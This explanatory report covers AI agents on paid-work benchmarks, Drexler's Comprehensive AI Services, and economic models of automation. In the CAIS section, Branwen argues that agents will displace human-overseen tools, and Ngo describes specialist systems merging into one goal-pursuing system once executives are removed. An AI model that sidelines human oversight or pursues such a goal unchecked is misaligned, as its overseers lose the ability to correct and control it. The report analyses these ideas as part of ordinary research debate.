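The claims about Astra also relied partly on another system's work. In the same month, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society observes that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. OpenAI's charter might still let the company count them together, but a definition that requires a single system would not.

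## Paid projects and office work given to AI agents

GPT-6 Astra can solve very hard mathematics problems, but that doesn't show whether it could draw a bathroom plan that a client would pay for. The most direct test is to give AI agents projects that clients have already paid for and compare their work with what the clients received.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers. They bought most of the projects from professionals on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different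 stone. Another asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover.

On average, a project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. A few large projects raise these averages, so the medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, computer-aided design, game development, audio and architecture.

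The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, belonging to a team or waiting weeks to see results, which probably makes the index easier for AI than remote work as a whole. But they also left out content writing, because AI could already do much of it, and this makes the index harder. An automation rate of 16% on the index therefore doesn't mean AI can do 16% of remote work.

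Three trained graders compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional left out something minor, the AI may too. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

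The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two people who each passed a random 3% of the projects would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers' later checks are better evidence that the grading was reliable. They re-examined every pass, and two of them regraded work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that the graders had rejected.

### The rise from 2.5% to about 16%

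| Agent | Results published | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July results, and the project counts are calculated from the percentages. The six projects that Manus passed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average price.

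Two early reports, the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The Center and the public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now give 15.8%. Neither organisation has explained the change. Passing 38 of 240 projects gives 15.8%, but no whole number of passes out of 240 gives 16.1%, so the earlier figure probably came from a slightly smaller set, such as 37 passes out of 230 or 38 out of 236. The difference is less than one project and much smaller than the uncertainty due to chance. With a sample of 240, the 95% range around Fable 5's score is about 12% to 21%.

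Neither organisation appears to have published scores for newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, so a result from July may already be well out of date.

### How much the setup and budget matter

The test conditions improved along with the models. In the original tests, the average attempt cost $2.34 and none cost more than $30. Agents that used a graphical desktop had an hour by default. For the July tests, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip if the work needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text it reads or writes.

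The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center says this helps because agents tend to overrate their own work.

So the rise to 15.8% reflects both better models and better conditions, and the published results don't separate the two. A clean comparison would run an older model under the new conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a partial answer. It reports that the testers had already added software and greatly extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%, so those changes were evidently not enough for that model. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is also hard to attribute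 to the setup, since both used the same one, though Fable 5 had three times the budget.

At these budgets, failed attempts become expensive. If Fable 5 cost $100 per project (a guess below its spending limit), each deliverable that passed would cost about $630. That is almost exactly the average price of the human work, and the buyer would still have to pay someone to find the one good deliverable in every six. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings leaves this cost out, because it assigns each project to the cheapest method that succeeds, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects the AI would pass. A buyer who sends the agent only the kinds of work it usually does well would pay much less. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* says that the cost of a task also depends heavily on the prompt, the effort setting and the software that runs the model.

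### Why AI graders gave too many passes

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI grader and set its pass mark to match the 3.3% pass rate that human graders had given four earlier agents. It then tried the AI grader on two newer models. The AI grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders had passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the AI grader passed 18.8% and human graders had passed 8.3%. The AI grader ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so developers could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last one, but it passed too many projects for employers to use it to estimate how much of the work is good enough to use.

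An AI grader tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker leaves in. In one project, the client wanted an accurate floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match it. To discover the mismatch, a grader has to open the model in the right program and look at it from several angles, and AI agents are still weak at this kind of software use.

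### Whether longer projects are harder

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by the length of task they can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

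This method fails on the Remote Labor Index. The Center grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that the agents' pass rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The agents fail at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. Other work that takes a person hours, such as coding or digital art, takes an agent minutes. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) similarly reports that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code.

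But length could still matter within each kind of work. For example, an agent might pass 80% of short coding projects, 40% of long ones and no music projects. If coding makes up a quarter of the short projects and half of the long ones, and the rest are music, the agent passes 20% of each group, and length seems to make no difference. Agents have passed too few projects in the index so far to check this field by field. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a reasonable guide to software work, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do an architect's work.

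### Twenty steps at 97% each

People expect long tasks to be harder because errors accumulate, as in LeCun's argument against language models. If errors are independent and never corrected, as that argument assumes, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of getting all 20 steps of a task right, and about a 30% chance for 40 steps. To reach 90% over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

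The result changes a great deal if the agent checks its work after each step and, when it finds an error, redoes the step once, again with a 97% chance of success. This assumes that the check never rejects correct work.

| Share of errors the check catches | Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 54% |
| 30% | 97.9% | 65% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 87% |
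| All | 99.9% | 98% |

Checking therefore helps more when the checker can see the errors. A programmer's agent can run the code and read the error message, which puts it near the bottom of the table. An agent that designs a ring has to notice that the prongs holding the stone look wrong, and if it couldn't see this while designing them, it will probably miss it when checking. The AI grader's excess passes suggest that such misses are common in visual work.

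An agent can also succeed at some tasks despite making errors that nobody catches. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires a long series of choices. A player can recover from a poor choice, so the chance of winning isn't the product of the chances of getting each choice right. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won only 17% of its runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

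The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. If an agent gets 97% of all steps right, and all its errors fall in the 3% of projects that need a skill it lacks, it completes 97% of projects rather than the 54% expected with independent errors. Pass rates on the Remote Labor Index are similar for short and long projects. This fits the pattern of missing skills better than steadily accumulating errors, which would make long projects fail far more often than short ones. On the index, however, the large majority of projects need a skill the agents lack.

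### GDPval and other tests of professional work

AI scores low on freelance projects but already does well on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experts wrote the tasks, which include preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment and answering a question about a government savings plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

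Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor that covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Experts wrote them |
| Usual output | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Short written answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
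| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grader | People | AI, using a checklist | People |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The same model can score very differently on these tests. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting, but passed only 2.5% of the freelance projects at its medium setting. The different effort settings are unlikely to explain most of this gap.

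The gap between GDPval and the index seems to come mainly from the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do best, while the index leaves out content writing and consists largely of visual and audio work. If a model could do 75% of written tasks and 5% of visual ones, it would score 68% on a test that was nine-tenths written and 12% on one that was nine-tenths visual. The index's early tests also put the agents at a disadvantage. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux desktop the agents used, and some agents had to make videos with a separate model that could not draw text accurately. Strictness doesn't explain the gap well, since in both tests people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Length doesn't either, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet AI scores much lower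 on it than on GDPval.

APEX-Agents tests agents in a messy workplace, where they have to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished drafts and files about other clients. None of the three tests lets the agent ask the client a question or submit a second draft after feedback, as a freelancer normally would. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with near-perfect scores would take over isolated tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people would spend more time planning and checking.

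Researchers also disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for picking fields by their share of the economy or from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations. They argue that many of these tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking where the best models will earn the most, but would be poor for estimating how much of today's office work AI can do, because most office workers don't do specialised work like chip design.

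### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on 11 tasks from its own work, which its employees can judge better than outside testers can. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

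Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. A model can meet the easy standards and miss the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. Someone still has to find the mistakes, which may take longer than doing the task.

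One of Astra's errors would have been especially harmful if nobody had noticed it, because it could have misled everyone who read the report. Asked to run a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fixing the limit took a one-line change.

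Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart with so much information that it was hard to read, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple, clear one. In general, the models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates this task and has removed it from the test. Removing such tasks suits a test that looks for AI's remaining weaknesses, but it means the average score will understate progress. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the score might stay near 65% even as AI takes over most of the work.

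The test is small, and another office would have different tasks and standards. Still, progress seems to have been quick. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate tasks from his own job in February, and the AI failed all of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard for an employee.

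### What agents lack when they fail

Agents might fail at paid work because they lack general intelligence, or because they lack particular things such as visual judgement, background knowledge, memory or skill with software. If they lack particular things, developers can supply them one at a time, and pass rates should jump in one field after another. Fixing one weakness should help less if agents lack general intelligence, because the same kind of error will turn up elsewhere.

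The failures on the Remote Labor Index mostly seem to come from specific problems. In the original tests, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, 35.7% were incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and 45.6% were of poor quality. A deliverable could have several of these faults. Many failures occurred because agents could not check visual or interactive work, such as buildings and games. The agents succeeded mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, and Mazeika and colleagues note that these draw on skills that current models already have.

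AI agents' software skills are also improving quickly. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored about 7 percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A lack of background and memory can't explain most of the failures on the index, because each project comes with everything it needs and fits into one session. It is a more plausible explanation for failures in office work. A designer who has worked at Epoch for a year has seen colleagues reject crowded charts and remembers why. But Fable 5.1 had examples to learn from and still missed the pattern, so more background alone might not have helped.

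The best evidence that something more general is missing comes from similar errors in unrelated kinds of work. Astra probably had the knowledge to recognise that a text limit can cut off an answer, but it didn't check whether its surprising result had an ordinary explanation. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a comparable failure in tax work. A fictional client asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve her tax exemption, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. A good accountant would have warned her without being asked. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, though the example is convincing on its own.

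Agents also do poorly at research without close direction. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which agents tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the published method. They spent thousands of dollars on computing, but their best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement. The experiment compared them with only one method, and most human researchers would also struggle to match a successful paper on demand.

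The gains from adding a critic complicate this reading. A second agent can often find faults that the first one missed, so the models seem to have at least some of the necessary judgement already, but the first agent doesn't apply it. If training or a better setup can make agents routinely check their own results, even the errors that look general may have a fairly specific remedy. Testers could investigate this by having a person point out each fault without suggesting a solution. If the agent then fixed most of them, its main weakness would be in finding faults rather than fixing them.

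An individual human freelancer would also fail most of the index, because each project compares the AI with someone who specialises in that kind of work. The professionals the researchers recruited had an average of 2,341 paid hours on Upwork. A skilled architect would probably fail the music projects, but that wouldn't show that the architect lacks general intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have many of people's general abilities, and could therefore take on new jobs as they appear. This is plausible for a single system, but it doesn't follow for a collection of specialist systems that each passed some of the projects.

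## Automating an economy with many specialised systems

If each project in the Remote Labor Index had its own specialist system that could complete it, clients would get all their work done without any one system being general AI. Someone would still have to build the specialists, choose the right one for each project and notice when none of them fits. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI systems could do these things too. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

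### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

A service in this sense does a bounded task with bounded resources. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which turns one text into another and then stops. It would translate better if it knew a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. A service can therefore combine a narrow function with broad knowledge, whereas Deep Blue was narrow in both respects.

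Services can also combine. Some would do nothing except choose and coordinate other services, and some would develop new ones. Take the clerk who handles a disputed foreign invoice six times a year, too rarely to justify building a specialist. On Drexler's list of development tasks, AI systems would:

1. Interpret the company's request and ask about anything unclear.
2. Suggest a design.
3. Build the new system and test it.
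4. Monitor it in use, collect feedback and upgrade it.

If AI did all this cheaply, six disputes a year might be enough.

Drexler argues that AI development services will appear because advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, and developing AI consists of human tasks. The reasoning is valid, but the claim that all human tasks can be automated is a hypothesis that anyone who doubts general AI would dispute. His more useful point is that AI can speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself, just as a factory can produce better machine tools without any tool redesigning itself. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

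At the EA Global conference in 2018, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". Together, the services would cover every task, as the clerk's five systems did. But a development service that could build a specialist for any task would itself be remarkably general. Drexler answers that development is also a collection of narrower services, and much of the dispute about CAIS is about whether such a collection can work well.

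### Whether agents would displace services

Gwern Branwen made an older argument against bounded systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, responding to a proposal called "Tool AI", in which AI only provides information and people decide what to do with it, as drivers do with Google Maps. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete such tools by being faster. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trade, even infinitely fast trading software can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, the human partner added a lot at first but, from about 2007, increasingly lost games through mistakes such as misclicks.

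Branwen also thinks agents will be more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to examine and which experiment to run next. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool if it has trained enough to learn when not to act.

These points are weaker objections to CAIS, because Drexler's services include agents. A program that trades in milliseconds is a service if its task and resources are bounded. Drexler accepts that speed is often critical in tactical actions, but argues that quality matters more in strategy, and that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop. Waymo already works somewhat like this, since its cars steer themselves and staff answer occasional questions. This arrangement would be harder to maintain if a company's rivals let AI change their strategy every hour.

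Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, responds to Drexler directly and accepts more of the proposal than Branwen's argument would suggest. Richard Ngo finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. Ngo's doubts are about what happens later:

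- Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write the reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.
- People use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them, especially if the merged system could pick up new tasks quickly.
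- Combining services for an unfamiliar task takes a broad understanding of the world, so the system that oversees them may have to be general.
- Companies will want to remove people. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, there is little reason to keep one, and the separate systems may merge into one that pursues a goal such as maximising shareholder value.

Drexler agrees that such a merger would be dangerous and, according to Ngo, considers it more relevant than other threats. He cites human organisations as an example of dividing tasks. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer could design a whole airliner alone, yet the company designs airliners by dividing knowledge and labour. The example is good, but it overstates what specialisation alone can achieve, because every engineer at the company also has general abilities and can notice when a colleague's drawing makes no sense.

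Since 2019, developers have mostly adapted one general-purpose model to many tasks, using instructions and some extra training, rather than training a separate system for each task. This supports Ngo's point about shared faculties. But customers often use these models in bounded roles, such as answering questions about one company's products, which is close to what Drexler described.

### Societies of specialist models

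*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a return to separate specialists, using small language models that are each expert in one domain and a lightweight general-purpose model as an orchestrator. To evaluate a new drug, the orchestrator would split the question into parts, send the legal part to a legal model and the chemical part to a biochemistry model, and combine the answers. When the law changed, the owner could replace the legal model without retraining the other models.

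To train a specialist, developers would start from an explicit description of its domain, such as a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts and relations like "this antibiotic strengthens that blood thinner". They would use the graph to generate problems with known answers, then train the model on them. Belova and colleagues expect a society of these specialists to approach the breadth of AGI and use far less energy, because only the relevant specialists run for each query.

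The approach looks strongest in fields that people have already formalised, such as mathematics and parts of medicine. It looks weaker for judgements that no knowledge graph covers, such as whether a chart is too crowded. The lightweight orchestrator is another weak point, because it would have to recognise which parts of a question are legal and notice when two specialists contradict each other. That resembles the job of Ngo's overseer. Claude, which successfully coordinated specialist tools in protein design, is a large general-purpose model.

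A market might do some of the coordinating instead. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which AI agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute. The agents gradually develop specialised roles, and the researchers have applied the system to mathematics, finance and hardware design.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. This seems to conflict with Agüera y Arcas's view that general AI arrived with the first large language models, unless he means a higher level of ability here. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes the essay's description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude" of models, memories and tools. The societies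 in the essay also include people and institutions. This makes the claim easier to accept but less informative about automation, because the general ability may come from the people.

Groups of AI agents still coordinate badly. Studies cited in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) found that multi-agent systems failed 41–87% of tasks across a range of workflows, for reasons including misaligned agents and lost context. Adding agents reduced performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. Coordination may be harder for specialised systems than for copies of one model. Copies have identical internal representations and can pass their complete working state to each other, while a legal model and a chemistry model would have to explain their work to each other.

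### What specialists and general-purpose models cost

The earlier comparison of five specialists with one general-purpose model counted only the cost of setting them up. Running costs usually favour specialists, because a small model needs less computation each time someone uses it. Suppose a company has these two ways to process documents, with invented prices:

| | Specialist | General-purpose model |
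|---|---|---|
| Building or setting up, with testing | $60,000 | $4,000 |
| Each document | 0.2 cents | 3 cents |

The specialised system costs $56,000 more at the start and saves 2.8 cents per document, so it breaks even after 56,000 / 0.028 = 2 million documents. A tax authority that processes 50 million documents a year would reach that number in about two weeks, while a company with 10,000 invoices a year would need 200 years.

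The general-purpose model is cheap to set up because its developer has already paid to train it and can spread that cost over many uses. If training cost $1 billion and customers sent a trillion requests, the training cost would be 0.1 cents per request. If the developer had trained the model just to process 2 million documents, it would be $500 per document.

This favours general-purpose models when there are many tasks that each come up fairly rarely. For 1,000 tasks with 100,000 uses each, a full set of specialists would cost $60.2 million at the same prices, compared with $7 million for the general-purpose model. But if a development service like Drexler's cut the cost of building each specialist to $5,000, the set would cost only $5.2 million. So whether specialists spread to the less common tasks depends heavily on how much they cost to build. The most promising way to reduce that cost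 may be to have a general-purpose model write the code and the training examples, in which case building the specialists would itself require a general-purpose model.

Paying for the most capable model can also be a mistake. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test at a company that handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. Rui Yang Teo and a co-author at MIT built a system of AI agents to investigate and resolve invoice errors, and ran it with different models on the same 44 invoices. A mid-priced combination resolved all 44, a budget one resolved 95%, and the most expensive one resolved 91%. All the failures were in identifying duplicate invoices, where the most capable model gave uncertain answers on borderline cases that a simpler one flagged.

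The best and worst results differ by only four invoices. If the two combinations were equally good, the chance of all four going the same way would be 6%, the same as four coin tosses all coming up heads. The test also compared cheaper models with more expensive ones, not specialists with general-purpose models. It is better evidence that the parts of a system have to suit each other. When Teo's team kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents, the system used 68% more computation per invoice, because the reasoning model had to clean up messy text. Adding a supervisor that could send work back made the system slower and no more accurate, though Teo thinks it might help with more ambiguous invoices.

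Much of the remaining difficulty comes from obstacles that have little to do with models, such as suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that the existing software can't handle. One regional division of the same company already processes 97% of its invoices without a person, while another processes 67%.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task limits total output even when every other task takes little time or money. Suppose a firm of 100 people writes reports that take 10 hours of work each, and new software can do 8 hours of that work instantly and for free. In a 40-hour week, the firm's 4,000 hours of work used to produce 4,000 / 10 = 400 reports. If everyone moves to the remaining work, the firm can finish 4,000 / 2 = 2,000 reports, five times as many. To finish more, it would have to speed up the remaining two hours of work or hire more people.

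In general, automating a share s of labour time can raise output by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s):

| Share of labour time automated | Maximum output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A fivefold rise would still be enormous. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes about 81 years to grow that much.

Reaching the maximum also requires that every employee can do the remaining work. If the last two hours of each report need a licensed engineer, and only 20 of the 100 employees have a licence, those 20 were already spending all 800 of their weekly hours on it. The firm would still finish 400 reports, and the other 80 employees would have nothing to do.

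The calculation assumes that every report needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. In practice, people use more of whatever becomes cheap. Economists often represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is output.
- X is the amount of work of the kind that machines take over.
- Z is the amount of work that only people can do.
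- a is the share of spending that goes to the first kind at the start, when X, Z and Y all equal 1.
- ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If σ is 0.5 and automated work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to human work.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows. Output then approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·Z, and more automated work can't raise it past that point. The table gives the limits when machines take over 80% of the work and X grows without end:

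| Elasticity σ | If people stay in their old tasks | If everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 time | 5 times |
| 1/3 | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| 1/2 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 2/3 | 25 times | 125 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The right-hand limits are five times the left-hand ones because moving everyone makes Z five times as large. Most of the gain can come from the early increases in automated work. With an elasticity of 1/2 and nobody changing tasks, ten times as much automated work multiplies output by 3.6, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by 4.8.

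The fivefold limit weakens when plentiful work can stand in for scarce work. If legal drafting becomes free but courts can't hear more cases, people can write clearer contracts and end up in court less often. The limit also weakens if tools speed up the tasks humans still do. Firms probably find more substitutes as they reorganise, so a bottleneck that seems fixed in the first year may ease by the tenth. Nobody knows the right elasticity for an economy full of AI, and the table shows how much the limit depends on it.

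### Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work

People could keep doing some tasks indefinitely without holding the economy back. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. For example, running power stations is probably bottleneck work, while acting in live theatre may be supplementary, since an economy can keep growing with the same number of actors.

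Restrepo assumes AGI, in the sense that computers can feasibly do all economically valuable work, and asks what happens as computing power grows. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. From then on, growth comes from adding computers. In Restrepo's slides, the amount of each kind of work, ω, is:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

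L is the labour people supply, Q is the computing power firms devote to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 10 units of computing power at $2 each, no firm has a reason to pay an accountant more than $20 an hour. In the long run, wages settle at this replacement cost.

People's share of total income also falls towards zero, but their wages don't have to fall for this to happen. If people and computers each earn $100, people have half the income. If the computers' earnings grow to $9,900 while people still earn $100, people's share falls to 1%.

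Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. The definition requires that machines can do all valuable work, but not that a single machine can do it all, so the results should apply equally to a complete set of specialised systems. If the set is incomplete, which tasks it leaves out matters more than how many. Growth could continue if the systems did everything except theatre, but if they did everything except repair power lines, growth would still depend on the number of people doing those repairs.

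### Coordination and wages

Using a production function means assuming that someone coordinates the work. Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, instead treat coordination as a separate ability in their model. They describe their results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts.

Their main example has 14 workers. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others work together. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding score c and average writing score w, 2 / (1/c + 1/w). This is a CES function with an elasticity of 1/2, so a low average in either skill limits the team's competence. A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A coder and a writer average 5 at each task, which gives them a competence of 5.

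Competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. The best size is:

m = 1.75 / (1 − k) − 1

Here k is the average coordination score of the firm's members. The best firm size is 6 when k is 0.75, the score for coders and writers, and 16.5 when k is 0.9. It grows without limit as k approaches 1. Past 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, so a single firm of AI agents can take over a large market.

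Imas and colleagues then introduce AI that anyone can copy for 1 unit of money per copy:

| Scenario | Coders' and writers' wage | Coordinators' wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at both tasks, but not at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second scenario, all 14 people keep their jobs but earn 30–46% less. More copies of the AI enter the market until the price of output falls to the AI's cost of production, and people's work sells at the new price. They stay because the alternative to working pays only 0.25, so wages in this model can fall a long way before employment does.

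Employment can also collapse suddenly. In another version, the alternative to working pays 1, the AI scores 4 at both tasks, and its coordination gradually improves. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, when firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed only by people. All twelve then lose their jobs at once.

The model assumes that there is only one type of machine, so every copy has the same weaknesses. This helps a mixed team of people compete with an AI that is better than the average person. But if a developer trained one AI to match the coders' scores and another to match the writers', the pair would also reach a competence of 5, and anyone could copy the pair. A society of specialist AIs would take away much of the human team's advantage.

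新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese article on the work, reports that the output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power of 0.48 to 0.68. Doubling a team therefore adds roughly 40–60% to its output, well short of the threshold. The researchers also tested 100 people in six subjects. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs, and a person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another. The last finding may reflect who took part, since psychologists have found the opposite for more than a century.

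### Employment and company results in 2026

Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. Real employers may behave differently from those in the model, because they rarely cut current employees' pay and can more easily hire fewer beginners.

The figures 新智元 reports for 2026 seem to fit this better, although the article doesn't name the studies behind them. In occupations exposed to AI, entry-level employment fell by 7.7–19% and starting pay by 4.2%. Experienced employees' jobs and pay held steady or rose. Start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer people than comparable companies. Imas and colleagues likewise see no big effect on total employment so far, but steady or rising demand for managers who can direct complex work. That fits their model, in which coordinators come to earn more than specialists, but companies would also want experienced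 staff if AI made too many mistakes to work unsupervised.

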